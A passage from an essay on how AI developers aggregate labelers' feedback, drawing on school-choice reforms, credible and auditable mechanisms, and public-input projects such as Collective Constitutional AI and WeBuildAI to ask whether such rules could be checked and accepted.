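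AI developers make many choices of this kind. For example, reducing labelers' comparisons to majority votes before training affects how much influence a minority has, though in the code it may look like data cleaning.

### What an AI company would have to offer

The successful reforms had several advantages. Someone had the authority to adopt the new rule and had to answer for it. Officials could see that the old system had failed. The new rule was simple enough to state and, at least in part, to check. People could see their own results.

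An AI company could adopt a new rule even faster than New York did, because a few managers can decide how to combine labelers' answers, and they don't have to hold a hearing first. Parents in Boston could question the School Committee before it voted, and Seattle's parents at least knew that their board was about to bring back the old rule. An AI company, however, could change how it weights feedback between model versions without telling anyone. Outsiders can compare a model with a published constitution or Model Spec, but the company writes that document and can revise it.

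In England, the national government decided which school admissions rules local authorities could use. A regulator could similarly forbid AI companies from using certain methods of combining feedback, or require them to disclose the method they use. This would make the companies accountable to an outside body, but the public would still have to trust that body.

It would also be hard to show that the present methods are failing. The theory shows that labelers can sometimes gain by lying, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Sönmez was in much the same position when he approached the Turkish authorities. A developer could look for evidence in its own data, as Boston did. It might truthfully tell one randomly chosen group of labelers that their answers will shape a model, and another group that they are only testing the software. If the first group gave more extreme answers on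 divisive questions, that would suggest some labelers were trying to steer the model.

### Whether anyone could check the rule

A strategyproof rule protects people only if the operator follows it. Suppose the two highest bids in a sealed-bid second-price auction are $100 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but the seller could pretend that somebody had bid $99, and the winner would have no way to tell. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a mechanism credible if its operator can't profit from cheating without any participant detecting it. An ascending auction gives the seller more reason to be honest, because a seller who invents rivals to push up the price could lose the sale if the last real bidder drops out.

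Families can check a good deal about a school assignment if the district publishes enough information. Let $\ell_{is}$ be student $i$'s position in school $s$'s priority order, counting from the top, and let $c_s$ be the position of the last student whom a full school admitted. Under deferred acceptance, the student should get the first school on their list for which

$$\ell_{is}\le c_s$$

or the first with seats to spare, if that comes earlier. A student who meets the cutoff at a school they ranked above their own has found a mistake. This is why New York's parents needed the lottery numbers. If the district published a false cutoff that was too strict, any student whom the school had admitted from below it could expose the error.

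When everyone shares the same result, cheating is harder to expose. If a school passes over a student for someone with lower priority, those two students can prove it by comparing their positions and results. But suppose that 1,001 labelers vote on how a model should behave and the company announces the wrong winner. No group of fewer than 501 could prove it, because all the votes outside the group might have gone the other way. Aram Grigoryan and Markus Möller, in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation and Social Choice Mechanisms*, study mechanisms in this way, by asking how many participants would have to pool what they know to detect that the operator had broken the rules. (Not every error in a school match is as easy to catch as a violated priority.)

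A company could reduce the problem by publishing labelers' comparisons without their names and giving each labeler a receipt for their own. Labelers could check that the company had included their answers, and anyone could recompute the combined result. The company would have to protect labelers' privacy, and it might not want to share the data with competitors. Outsiders would also have to trust that the labelers were real people.

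Even then, they could check only how the company combined the answers. Training a model on the result takes many further steps, which few outsiders could afford to repeat. If the finished model didn't behave as the labelers had asked, the cause might be dishonesty, other training data or an ordinary failure to generalise. An independent auditor with access to the company's systems might be able to tell which, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

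The residency match shows that people may tolerate some of this. Applicants can't check each other's lists, and almost all those surveyed in 2017 trusted the organisers to run the algorithm honestly. In several years the algorithm also failed to find a stable matching, which researchers reported from a private communication with Peranson. But the organisers have no product to sell and little to gain from sending a particular doctor to a particular hospital, whereas an AI company has commercial reasons to prefer some behaviour, such as answers that keep people using its product.

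### Whether public input makes people more accepting

AI companies have begun to consult the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on other tests. For *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI (2025) compared the judgements of more than 1,000 people from around the world with its Model Spec. It made some of the changes their answers suggested and decided against others.

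These exercises show that companies can collect public views and act on them, but not that the public accepts the resulting models more readily. People who took part may feel that the company listened to them, but they are a tiny share of its users. Everyone else has to judge the process from the company's description of it. OpenAI also kept the final decision on every change.

*WeBuildAI* (Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) offers some encouraging evidence from a smaller setting, a service that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped build a model of their own views, and these models then voted on where each donation should go. Taking part made people see the process as fairer and taught them more about how the algorithm worked.

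The food service had most of the advantages of the earlier reforms. Participants knew who ran it, each donation went to a particular place, and they could inspect the models that voted on their behalf. The study's evidence is also mostly about people who helped design the algorithm, whereas a chatbot company needs the acceptance of millions who didn't. A closer test would show users a refusal or a disputed answer from the same model, give only some of them a true account of how the public helped write its rules, and ask them all whether they accept the response. It should include people whose side lost the vote, since they have the most reason to object.
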